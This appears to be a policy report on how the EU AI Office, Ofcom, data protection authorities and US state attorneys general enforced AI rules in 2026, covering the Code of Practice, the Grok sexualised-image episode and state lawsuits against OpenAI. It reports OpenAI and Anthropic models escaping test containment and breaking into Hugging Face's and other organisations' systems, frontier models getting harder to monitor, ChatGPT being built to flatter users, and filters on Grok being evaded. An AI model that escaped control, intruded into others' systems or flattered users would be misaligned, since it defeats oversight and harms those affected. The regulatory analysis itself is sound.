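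Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not say how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, provides the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

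A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a signature is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed when their models broke out of tests in 2026.

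The deadline for complying also depends on when a model was released. Developers have had to meet the rules for new models since 2 August 2025, although the Office could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, gets the extra time, but GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off, does not. Most commercial models from before the cut-off will have few users by 2027. The extra time matters more for models with published weights, because people can keep using copies long after the developer stops supporting them.

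A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. Article 54 exempts some openly published models, but not those with systemic risk. The representative must check that the developer has prepared the required documentation, keep a copy for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why.

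This is more than the GDPR requires of a representative, but Article 101 fines still fall on the developer. If a foreign company ignored a fine, the Commission could have the same trouble collecting it as the authorities that fined Clearview. It would have a stronger threat than they did, because it could restrict the model across the whole Union, but a restriction would do little against a developer that had already published the model's weights.

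### The first requests for information

The Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which it questions a developer without using its formal powers. WSGR Data Advisor reports that these dialogues continue alongside enforcement. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the Office, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

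The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed them two days later in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security practices, while more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

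Later reports differ. According to a Reuters article in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), all 30 or more companies received safety questions in late August and copyright questions afterwards. Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Her interview from the week of the requests is the better source, and Mätzler's account fits it, since he says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions under Article 55. The Office may have sent some of the copyright questions in September, but there is no other evidence of a separate round that month.

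On 9 October, Virkkunen set out the three subjects of the security questions for the scientific panel. Constantin reports that the first was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape. The Office also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that one aim was to prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model.

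The Commission has not published a list of recipients. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese commentary adds Google, but the Commission has not confirmed this. Some developers of advanced models did not receive the security questions because the Office already had what Virkkunen called a very close dialogue with them.

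The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request receives a second one and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. The second request adds some delay, but little compared with the years that Irish data protection inquiries take.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received further questions about their testing incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
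|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about the incidents |
| Late August | First formal requests, on security and copyright |
| October | Further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| December | The Commission is still assessing the replies |

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The main test of the Office's powers came in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models that were being tested gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face and three other organisations.

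Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had privately informed the Commission of these incidents before they became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

Nobody has said publicly why the Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, but its follow-up questions suggest a likely reason. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members of the scientific panel helped write the questions. The Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The voluntary documents had presumably focused on incidents that were already known,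 and a regulator needs to know about the others too. The panel's experts were concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

The Office's power to punish anyone for the incidents is less clear, because Article 2 exempts testing before release. The Act's definitions create two further obstacles, according to the Chinese commentary. A "general-purpose AI model" does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. If a company never released the model that escaped, it may not count as the provider of a general-purpose model, in which case neither Article 53 nor Article 55 would apply to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reached a similar conclusion, telling Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to call an escape during development a form of putting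 an agent into service.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the entire life cycle of a model. An anonymous official gave Euronews a narrower reading, which Bot Mutiny quotes: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this reading, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

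The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but it is a weak legal argument. EU product law treats a product as placed on the market when a company supplies it for distribution or use there. Hugging Face did not receive OpenAI's agent as a customer, and affecting the EU market is not the same as releasing a product on it. The exemption has no rule on accidents. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that means planned trials outside a laboratory.

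The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were irrelevant. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The case would then concern what the company did about a foreseeable danger rather than the escape itself.

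Suppose a developer tests a model in June, the model escapes, and the developer releases it in Europe in September. From September the developer must have assessed the model's risks, and the June escape is obvious evidence of a risk. The Office can ask what happened in June and fine the developer if its assessment ignored the escape. If the developer abandons the model instead of releasing it, the Office has a much weaker case. The exemption for testing before release does not protect a developer that was testing a model already on the market.

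OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that they can't be fined for the incidents, which took place before the Commission gained its power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. The Commission could reply that the duties in Article 55 already applied and only the penalty was new. It would be safer to base a fine on something the companies did or failed to do after that date, such as continuing to use inadequate containment.

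Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack. If the report is correct, the notification gives some support to the Commission's position, though a cautious company might notify a regulator without accepting that it had to.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law, and no court had ruled on the exemption.

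### Staff, expertise and access to models

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026. Soares reports that 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Another count, from just before enforcement began, was 36. Staff turnover or different ways of counting could explain these small differences.

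McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described a team of 38 more people as already joining. Soares reports more precisely that the Commission had proposed the posts, but that they still depended on the EU budget for 2027.

The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people, about a quarter of the staff of Ireland's data protection authority. The gap is smaller relative to workload, since that authority handles thousands of complaints a year and the Office supervises a few dozen model developers. But the Office also has to supervise many AI systems under the Digital Omnibus, and it is competing for specialists with the companies it investigates. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

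Outside experts can make up part of the difference. The Office can draw on the scientific panel, a pool of AI safety firms and a lead scientific adviser. These experts can design a test or judge a developer's results, but they can't replace officials who know the case, handle confidential evidence and write decisions that courts will uphold.

Expertise is also of limited use without access to the model. Article 92 lets the Office demand access to a model on the market, but the dispute over the research exemption makes its power over unreleased models uncertain. Before release, European authorities mostly depend on what developers offer. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

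Britain has more experience of testing frontier models this way, and its record shows the weakness of voluntary access. Developers can refuse a test, and they may do so when the results would matter most. According to reports in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the country's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The institute still published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so cooperation did not end altogether.

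The Office's other evidence comes largely from the developers themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Office to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Building the capacity first would be sensible, because the power to demand information is of little use if the Office can't check the answers.

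### Pressure from Washington

The AI Office is part of the Commission and lacks the independence that the GDPR gives data protection authorities. The Commission also negotiates with the United States on trade and security, and its political leadership can weigh a fine on OpenAI against its interests in those negotiations.

The United States is openly pressuring the EU over its enforcement of digital rules against American companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", Soares reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests too.

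There is no evidence that such threats have delayed a case against a frontier provider. The Google fine is evidence that the Commission will sometimes act despite the political consequences. The evidence from AI is weaker, because requests for information carry little political risk for the Commission. A formal investigation of two leading American companies would be a better test, and a fine would be better still.

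American policy can also affect which models are available for the EU to regulate. Bertuzzi mentions a Mythos-based model that Anthropic withdrew under US export controls because it could carry out cyberattacks. If export controls keep a model out of Europe, the EU's power to restrict it makes little difference, and European officials may find it harder to examine a system that could still be used to attack European networks.

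The Commission also faces pressure to enforce more strictly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a political ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, criticised the Commission's enforcement after the summer's incidents as too weak. Von der Leyen had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and political drawbacks if other countries did not follow.

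### One regulator instead of 27

Central enforcement has ended forum shopping between EU countries for frontier models and sped up the first step. The Office sent its first requests after three weeks, whereas almost a year passed before the Irish authority wrote to OpenAI about the Dutch complaint over its training data.

Taking the first step quickly does not guarantee a quick result. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission's platform regulators, who opened proceedings against X within months of gaining their powers but fined nobody in the first year.

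Under centralized enforcement, a mistake in Brussels, such as choosing the wrong priorities, affects all 27 countries. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, wants the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, because discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights would then receive too little attention. If enforcement were divided, one country could pursue cyberattacks and loss of control while another pursued harms to fundamental rights, but the AI Office has to set priorities for all of them.

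National authorities are only a partial safeguard if the AI Office chooses badly. A data protection authority can still act over personal data, as Italy's did against ChatGPT, but it can't order a developer to reduce the risk of a cyberattack under the AI Act. The scientific panel can alert the Office but can't make it respond. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but that would take far too long in an emergency. The Digital Services Act now covers ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives regulators another way to examine the service. However, the Commission enforces that law too, so it doesn't provide a check from outside Brussels.

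One central body is still better for frontier safety, because few countries could assemble a team able to test these models. That depends on whether the Office gets enough staff and whether the Commission is willing to act against American companies, and neither is certain.

Under centralized enforcement, developers can still choose whether to release a model, and that choice may matter more than where they are based. If the narrow reading of the research exemption is correct, a company can keep its most capable model outside the Act by not releasing it. The company could still use the model to write software, run experiments and build the next generation of models, and the AI Office could not demand access until the model was released.

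## How regulators responded to Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people could post a photograph of someone on X and ask Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress that person. Grok often complied in public, even when the photograph showed a child. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States responded under different laws, so the episode is close to a natural comparison of their methods. Eleven months later, none of them was known to have ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

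Estimates of the number of images differ. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The center's research of 22 January, reported by LexisNexis, estimated a total of about three million images of women and children. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the second includes children and covers a period that DW gives as "less than two weeks".

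*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. DW more cautiously describes tens of thousands of images that "appear to depict children".

### Who acted, and when

The outcry has no single starting date, so the table counts days from 5 January 2026, when Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X.

| Authority | Law | First known step | Days | Known effect on the product | Status in early December 2026 |
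|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | Online Safety Act | Contacted X, 5 January; investigation, 12 January | 0; 7 | Stricter age gates on X | Open, no findings |
| Data protection authority, Italy | GDPR | Warning, 8 January | 3 | Unclear | No known decision |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Powers to block online services | Temporary blocks, January | – | No local access for a time | Blocks were temporary |
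| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | 21 | None shown since it opened | Open |
| Data protection regulator (ICO), Britain | Data protection law | Investigation, 3 February | 29 | None shown | No known decision |
| Data protection authority, Ireland | GDPR | Inquiry, 17 February | 43 | None shown | No known decision |
| Prosecutors, France | Criminal law | Under way by 21 March | At most 75 | None shown | No known outcome |
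| Attorneys general, Virginia and Oregon | Claims of harm to consumers | Lawsuits, 23 November | 322 | None shown | Recently filed |

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* cites a Reuters report that also names India, Japan and the Philippines among the countries that investigated Grok, demanded removals or temporarily blocked it. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Elon Musk, who controls both companies, of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

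Ofcom moved fastest of the regulators that opened formal cases. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information within about a week. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

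The European Commission did not use its head start on Grok. It had asked X about the chatbot on 19 September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts Grok had written that summer, according to IT-Online. On 5 December it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data, in a case opened in December 2023. If the Grok investigation takes as long, a decision will come in January 2028.

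The formal investigations in Brussels, London and Dublin all opened within 43 days of Ofcom's first contact. The Commission opened its investigation after Ofcom but before the two data protection authorities, so neither central nor national regulators were clearly faster at this stage. These differences of a few weeks have mattered little because the investigations have taken much longer.

Two American attorneys general acted last but went straight to court. They argue that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The defendants include SpaceX, the companies' current parent, Barmann reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

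### What changed the product

X changed the image tool at least twice in January. It first limited the tool to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, but everyone else was still exposed to them. Later that month it announced further measures. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*, attributes these measures to pressure from European regulators. On the day the EU investigation opened, a Commission official said the measures had not convinced the Commission.

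The effect of regulators is hard to separate from that of publicity. Ofcom contacted X because of reports about the images, and X prepared its answer while the reports continued. The Commission, the ICO and Ireland opened their formal investigations after the January changes, so the investigations can't have caused the changes, though X may have acted in the hope of avoiding investigation. The effect of Italy's order over chatbots on WhatsApp is much clearer, because Meta responded by exempting only users with Italian telephone numbers.

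The clearest effect of a regulator on X was a fix to its age checks, which had little to do with Grok. While examining X's evidence, Ofcom found that some account holders could view pornography without proving that they were adults. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Publicity about Grok is unlikely to explain the fix, because the fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports that had prompted the investigation.

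In October, Ofcom dropped its examination of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had breached them. It continued to examine X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Like Ireland's settlements with AI companies, the bargain gave users a quick improvement without a ruling. Narrowing the investigation may help Ofcom finish the more serious part sooner.

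Despite the January measures, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June. Instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. The filing gave investors a reason to care about the investigations before any of them had led to a fine.

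Blocking Grok was the most direct measure available because it cut off local access without X's cooperation. But a block also prevents every harmless use of the chatbot there, and it doesn't stop someone in London from sexualising a Malaysian woman's photograph.

### What each law can reach

| Law | Question for the authority | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | A chatbot that is not part of a covered service |
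| GDPR | Did the company use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Images of invented people |
| Online Safety Act | Did X assess the risk of illegal content, prevent it and remove it quickly? | Many images made in private chatbot sessions |

On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a gap in British law prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users can see each other's content. Ofcom can therefore investigate X when someone asks Grok for a fake intimate image in a public thread there. But the Act's rules on illegal content do not apply when someone makes the image in a private session with the standalone chatbot, provided the chatbot does not search the web or share the image. The Act may require age checks if the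 image is pornographic, but these do not protect the person pictured.

Digital Policy Alert overstates this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate its age checks.

Two other British laws cover part of the gap. The ICO is investigating xAI as well as X over how they developed and deployed Grok. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create such an image or ask for one, which lets the police pursue users.

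The difficulty in the EU is that regulators' inquiries overlap. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to send the Commission a special risk report before adding functions that critically affect the platform's risks. Ireland's data protection authority is examining whether X carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data. These duties are separate and carry separate penalties, but both concern what X examined before it launched the tool.

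X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between Grok and the social network and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X could argue that Grok is a separate product. If the Commission accepted that argument, a platform could keep a dangerous function out of its risk reports by giving it to a sister company.

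Ireland's inquiry is separate from the one it opened in 2025 into the use of public posts to train Grok. A third EU law, the AI Act, puts Grok under the AI Office's supervision.

### The duty to cooperate

No EU procedure combines the Commission's case with Ireland's. The main rule on how such authorities must treat each other comes from the Court of Justice's July 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21).

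Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta in 2019 to stop combining data from Facebook, its other services and outside websites without users' consent. It considered the practice an abuse of Meta's market power, and relied on the GDPR to explain why. Meta replied that a competition authority had no right to apply data protection law, especially since Meta's lead data protection authority was in Ireland.

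The Court held that a competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But the EU treaties require authorities to cooperate sincerely, so the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, although it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.

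If the position is unclear, or a data protection authority is already examining the conduct, the competition authority must consult it and ask whether to wait. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not do so, or does not object, the competition authority can continue. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted German data protection authorities and the Irish one, and none had objected.

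The judgment concerned a national competition authority, but the duty of sincere cooperation also binds the EU's institutions, so the Commission probably has to take similar steps in its case against X. If the Commission wanted to base part of its decision on the view that Grok had no right to alter photographs of people who had never joined X, it would be relying on an answer to a GDPR question that falls within Ireland's inquiry. It would have to ask the Irish authority about its plans, and might have to wait for the Irish decision.

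The Commission can avoid the delay by confining its case to X's risk assessment, which does not require it to decide whether the data use was lawful. Ireland can leave the spread of the images across X to the Commission. Both cases can then proceed, but neither authority judges the launch as a whole. The Court's "reasonable time" is also vague, and an authority whose large technology cases typically take three years may consider a long period reasonable.

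Coordination also affects whether regulators can fine a company under two laws for the same conduct. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects companies as well as people from being punished twice for the same offence. In a 2022 case about bpost, the Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice allowed separate proceedings over the same facts under two laws with different aims, on three conditions. The law must make clear that both proceedings are possible, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must not be excessive.

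Together, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR would allow fines on X of up to 10% of worldwide turnover over the January images. The total must be proportionate, so it is very unlikely to be that high. If Ireland fined X years after the Commission did, without coordinating with it, X might also have a defence against the second fine. Poor coordination can therefore lose authorities money as well as delay enforcement. The EU's limits on combined fines don't apply to Britain's, which can reach 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act alone.

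### The ban from 2 December 2026

While these investigations continued, the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May to add a ban on "nudification" to the EU's AI Act. Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). By then, 175 days after Ofcom first contacted X, no EU regulator had finished a case.

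The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Agreeing to X's terms of service would be unlikely to meet that standard.

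According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the ban prohibits companies from selling a system intended to make such images, or one without reasonable safety measures against making them. It also prohibits anyone from using a system to make them.

An app that advertises its ability to undress people clearly falls under the first rule. Grok is more likely to fall under the second, because it has many legitimate uses. The outcome would then depend on whether xAI's safety measures were reasonable. A filter that blocks the word "undress" but allows "replace the dress with nothing" would probably not be. The question is harder if a determined user defeats several layers of protection. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when the ban took effect, with comments due by 8 January 2027.

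The ban also covers a narrower range of images than the image counts do. An edited photograph of a woman in a bikini can be sexualised and humiliating without showing her intimate parts or any sexual activity. The ban does not apply to images made before 2 December, but even if it did, an unknown share of the millions of images from January might fall outside it. The Commission could consider all of those images under the Digital Services Act.

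On the first day of the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to send requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading through their services. As with Berlin's notices about DeepSeek, such pressure does not close the apps' own websites.

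That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. Their operators had known the date since the summer and most had evidently decided to carry on, though one afternoon is too short to judge enforcement.

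### Whether existing law was enough

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of illegal images, and the GDPR restricted what a company could do with someone's photograph. Both laws gave regulators grounds to investigate within weeks, and no authority in Brussels or Dublin said it lacked the power to act against X.

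EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban even though Article 112 of the AI Act already had a process for adding prohibited practices. It also noted that European companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported the ban, while Finland worried that new prohibitions would delay the rest of the amending law. The law was nevertheless ready before the August deadline.

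Supporters reply that the older laws left out too many of the companies involved. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that national laws on digital sexual violence vary widely across the EU, and that a ban in the AI Act would hold the systems' providers and deployers accountable. Criminal law may cover a man who uses an app to undress a colleague's photograph, but not the company that sold him the app. The Digital Services Act's duties to assess systemic risks apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, which excludes small nudification sites.

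A breach of the ban is also easier to prove. To show under the Digital Services Act that X's assessment and safeguards were inadequate for a platform with millions of users, the Commission has to study internal documents and argue about probabilities. To check compliance with the ban, an inspector could upload a photograph of a consenting colleague and see whether the system asks for proof of consent before removing the clothes. A company could still dispute what counts as a reasonable safeguard, but the dispute would start from a test that anyone can repeat.

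The case for the ban is therefore strong for small, dedicated apps but weaker for X, which already had clear duties and a regulator with the power to enforce them. The AI Act raises the maximum fine from 6% to 7% of turnover, a minor change for a company that has not yet been fined over the images. The Commission is responsible for enforcing both laws against X. If staffing, legal caution or American pressure is slowing its Grok investigation, a second legal basis will not remove those causes.

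The ban may matter more to people who do not want to wait for a regulator, because the Commission says individuals and organisations can enforce it directly in court. A woman who finds a fake intimate image of herself could sue the company behind the tool without first persuading an authority to investigate, though she would have to pay for the case and find a defendant over whom the court has jurisdiction.

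## Coordination without a lead authority in the United States and between countries

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in eight different courts. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. None of these authorities needed another's permission, and OpenAI could not have ended the state cases by moving its headquarters. The United States has no lead authority for such cases and no equivalent of the European Data Protection Board. Cooperation among its states is voluntary, as it mostly is among countries outside the EU.

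### How states join forces

Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who enforces the state's consumer protection law. These laws generally ban "unfair or deceptive" practices, so even those that never mention AI can apply to a company that exaggerates the safety of its chatbot.

*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) describes how state attorneys general run a joint case. One office, or a small group called the executive committee, leads the investigation. The states send the company similar demands for information, share what they receive under "common-interest agreements" and negotiate together, but each state files its own lawsuit. Many cases end before a lawsuit because the company signs an informal agreement to change its conduct. Under most of these agreements, a later breach counts as initial proof that the company broke the law.

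An official told Privacy Daily (2025) that the state whose law gives it the strongest authority takes the lead in privacy cases. A company therefore can't choose the leading state by opening an office there. The leading state has much less control than a lead authority under the GDPR, since it can't close the case for other states.

Attorneys general at a 2022 conference stressed that any state can leave a joint case at any time, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. The National Association of Attorneys General provides administrative help but does not decide whom to investigate or how. The association explains that if 40 states settle with a company, there are 40 separate settlement agreements.

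A state that leaves a multistate action keeps its own claims. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements*, five states stayed out of a 2021 national opioid settlement with Johnson & Johnson and resolved or pursued their claims separately. A federal settlement does not bind the states either. New Hampshire and other states continued their case against the ticket seller Live Nation after the federal government settled, Business NH Magazine reports.

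This independence means one regulator can pursue a case that another has dropped. The FTC dropped an investigation of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2001 because the company had broken no promise to consumers. Ten states argued that tracking people without clear notice was still unfair. As Citron recounts, DoubleClick agreed to adopt a privacy policy, let people refuse tracking and undergo annual audits for three years.

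States can also cooperate on a large scale. They have reached about 25 to 35 joint consumer settlements a year, according to a 2021 article by the National Association of Attorneys General. After a data breach at the credit agency Equifax, fifty attorneys general obtained a settlement that provided $425 million for consumers and $175 million for the states.

Joint cases are often slow, partly because the states have to negotiate confidentiality agreements and reconcile different laws. Dishman (2021) adds in *Selling Data Protection Law* that settlements can contain conflicting terms and that state courts rarely examine them closely. Mondaq reports that attorneys general have also complained that executive committees sometimes divide settlement money unfairly.

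### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI first, on 1 June 2026, after an investigation that its attorney general had expanded to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit has ten counts and seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

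The eight states that followed in October each used their own courts.

| State | Court |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court |
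| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their suits against OpenAI, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

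The complaints also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The AI Act's research exemption doesn't apply under state consumer laws, so Iowa may avoid the European dispute over models that escape during testing. But it will probably have to connect the tests to consumers in Iowa, which is harder than showing that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice.

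Besides penalties and damages, the states want courts to make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This goes much further than anything European authorities have publicly demanded of a frontier provider. Such an order from a county court in Arkansas could affect users everywhere, because OpenAI doesn't develop a separate model for each state. The judge would also have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

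OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants states to adopt policies for the whole industry. It must now defend itself against many of the same claims in nine state courts. California courts have combined many of the private suits against the company into one proceeding, but no common procedure covers cases in nine states' courts. If Iowa's court finds that OpenAI misled parents and Kansas's finds that it did not, both judgments can stand.

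A joint settlement could avoid that outcome. After the 2008 financial crisis, states sued the credit rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's in various state courts and eventually settled together for more than $2 billion, according to Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*. Eight attorneys general, all Republicans except Arizona's, are suing OpenAI, compared with the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A settlement with these eight states would not stop California or New York from suing later.

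### The sale of Character.AI's chats

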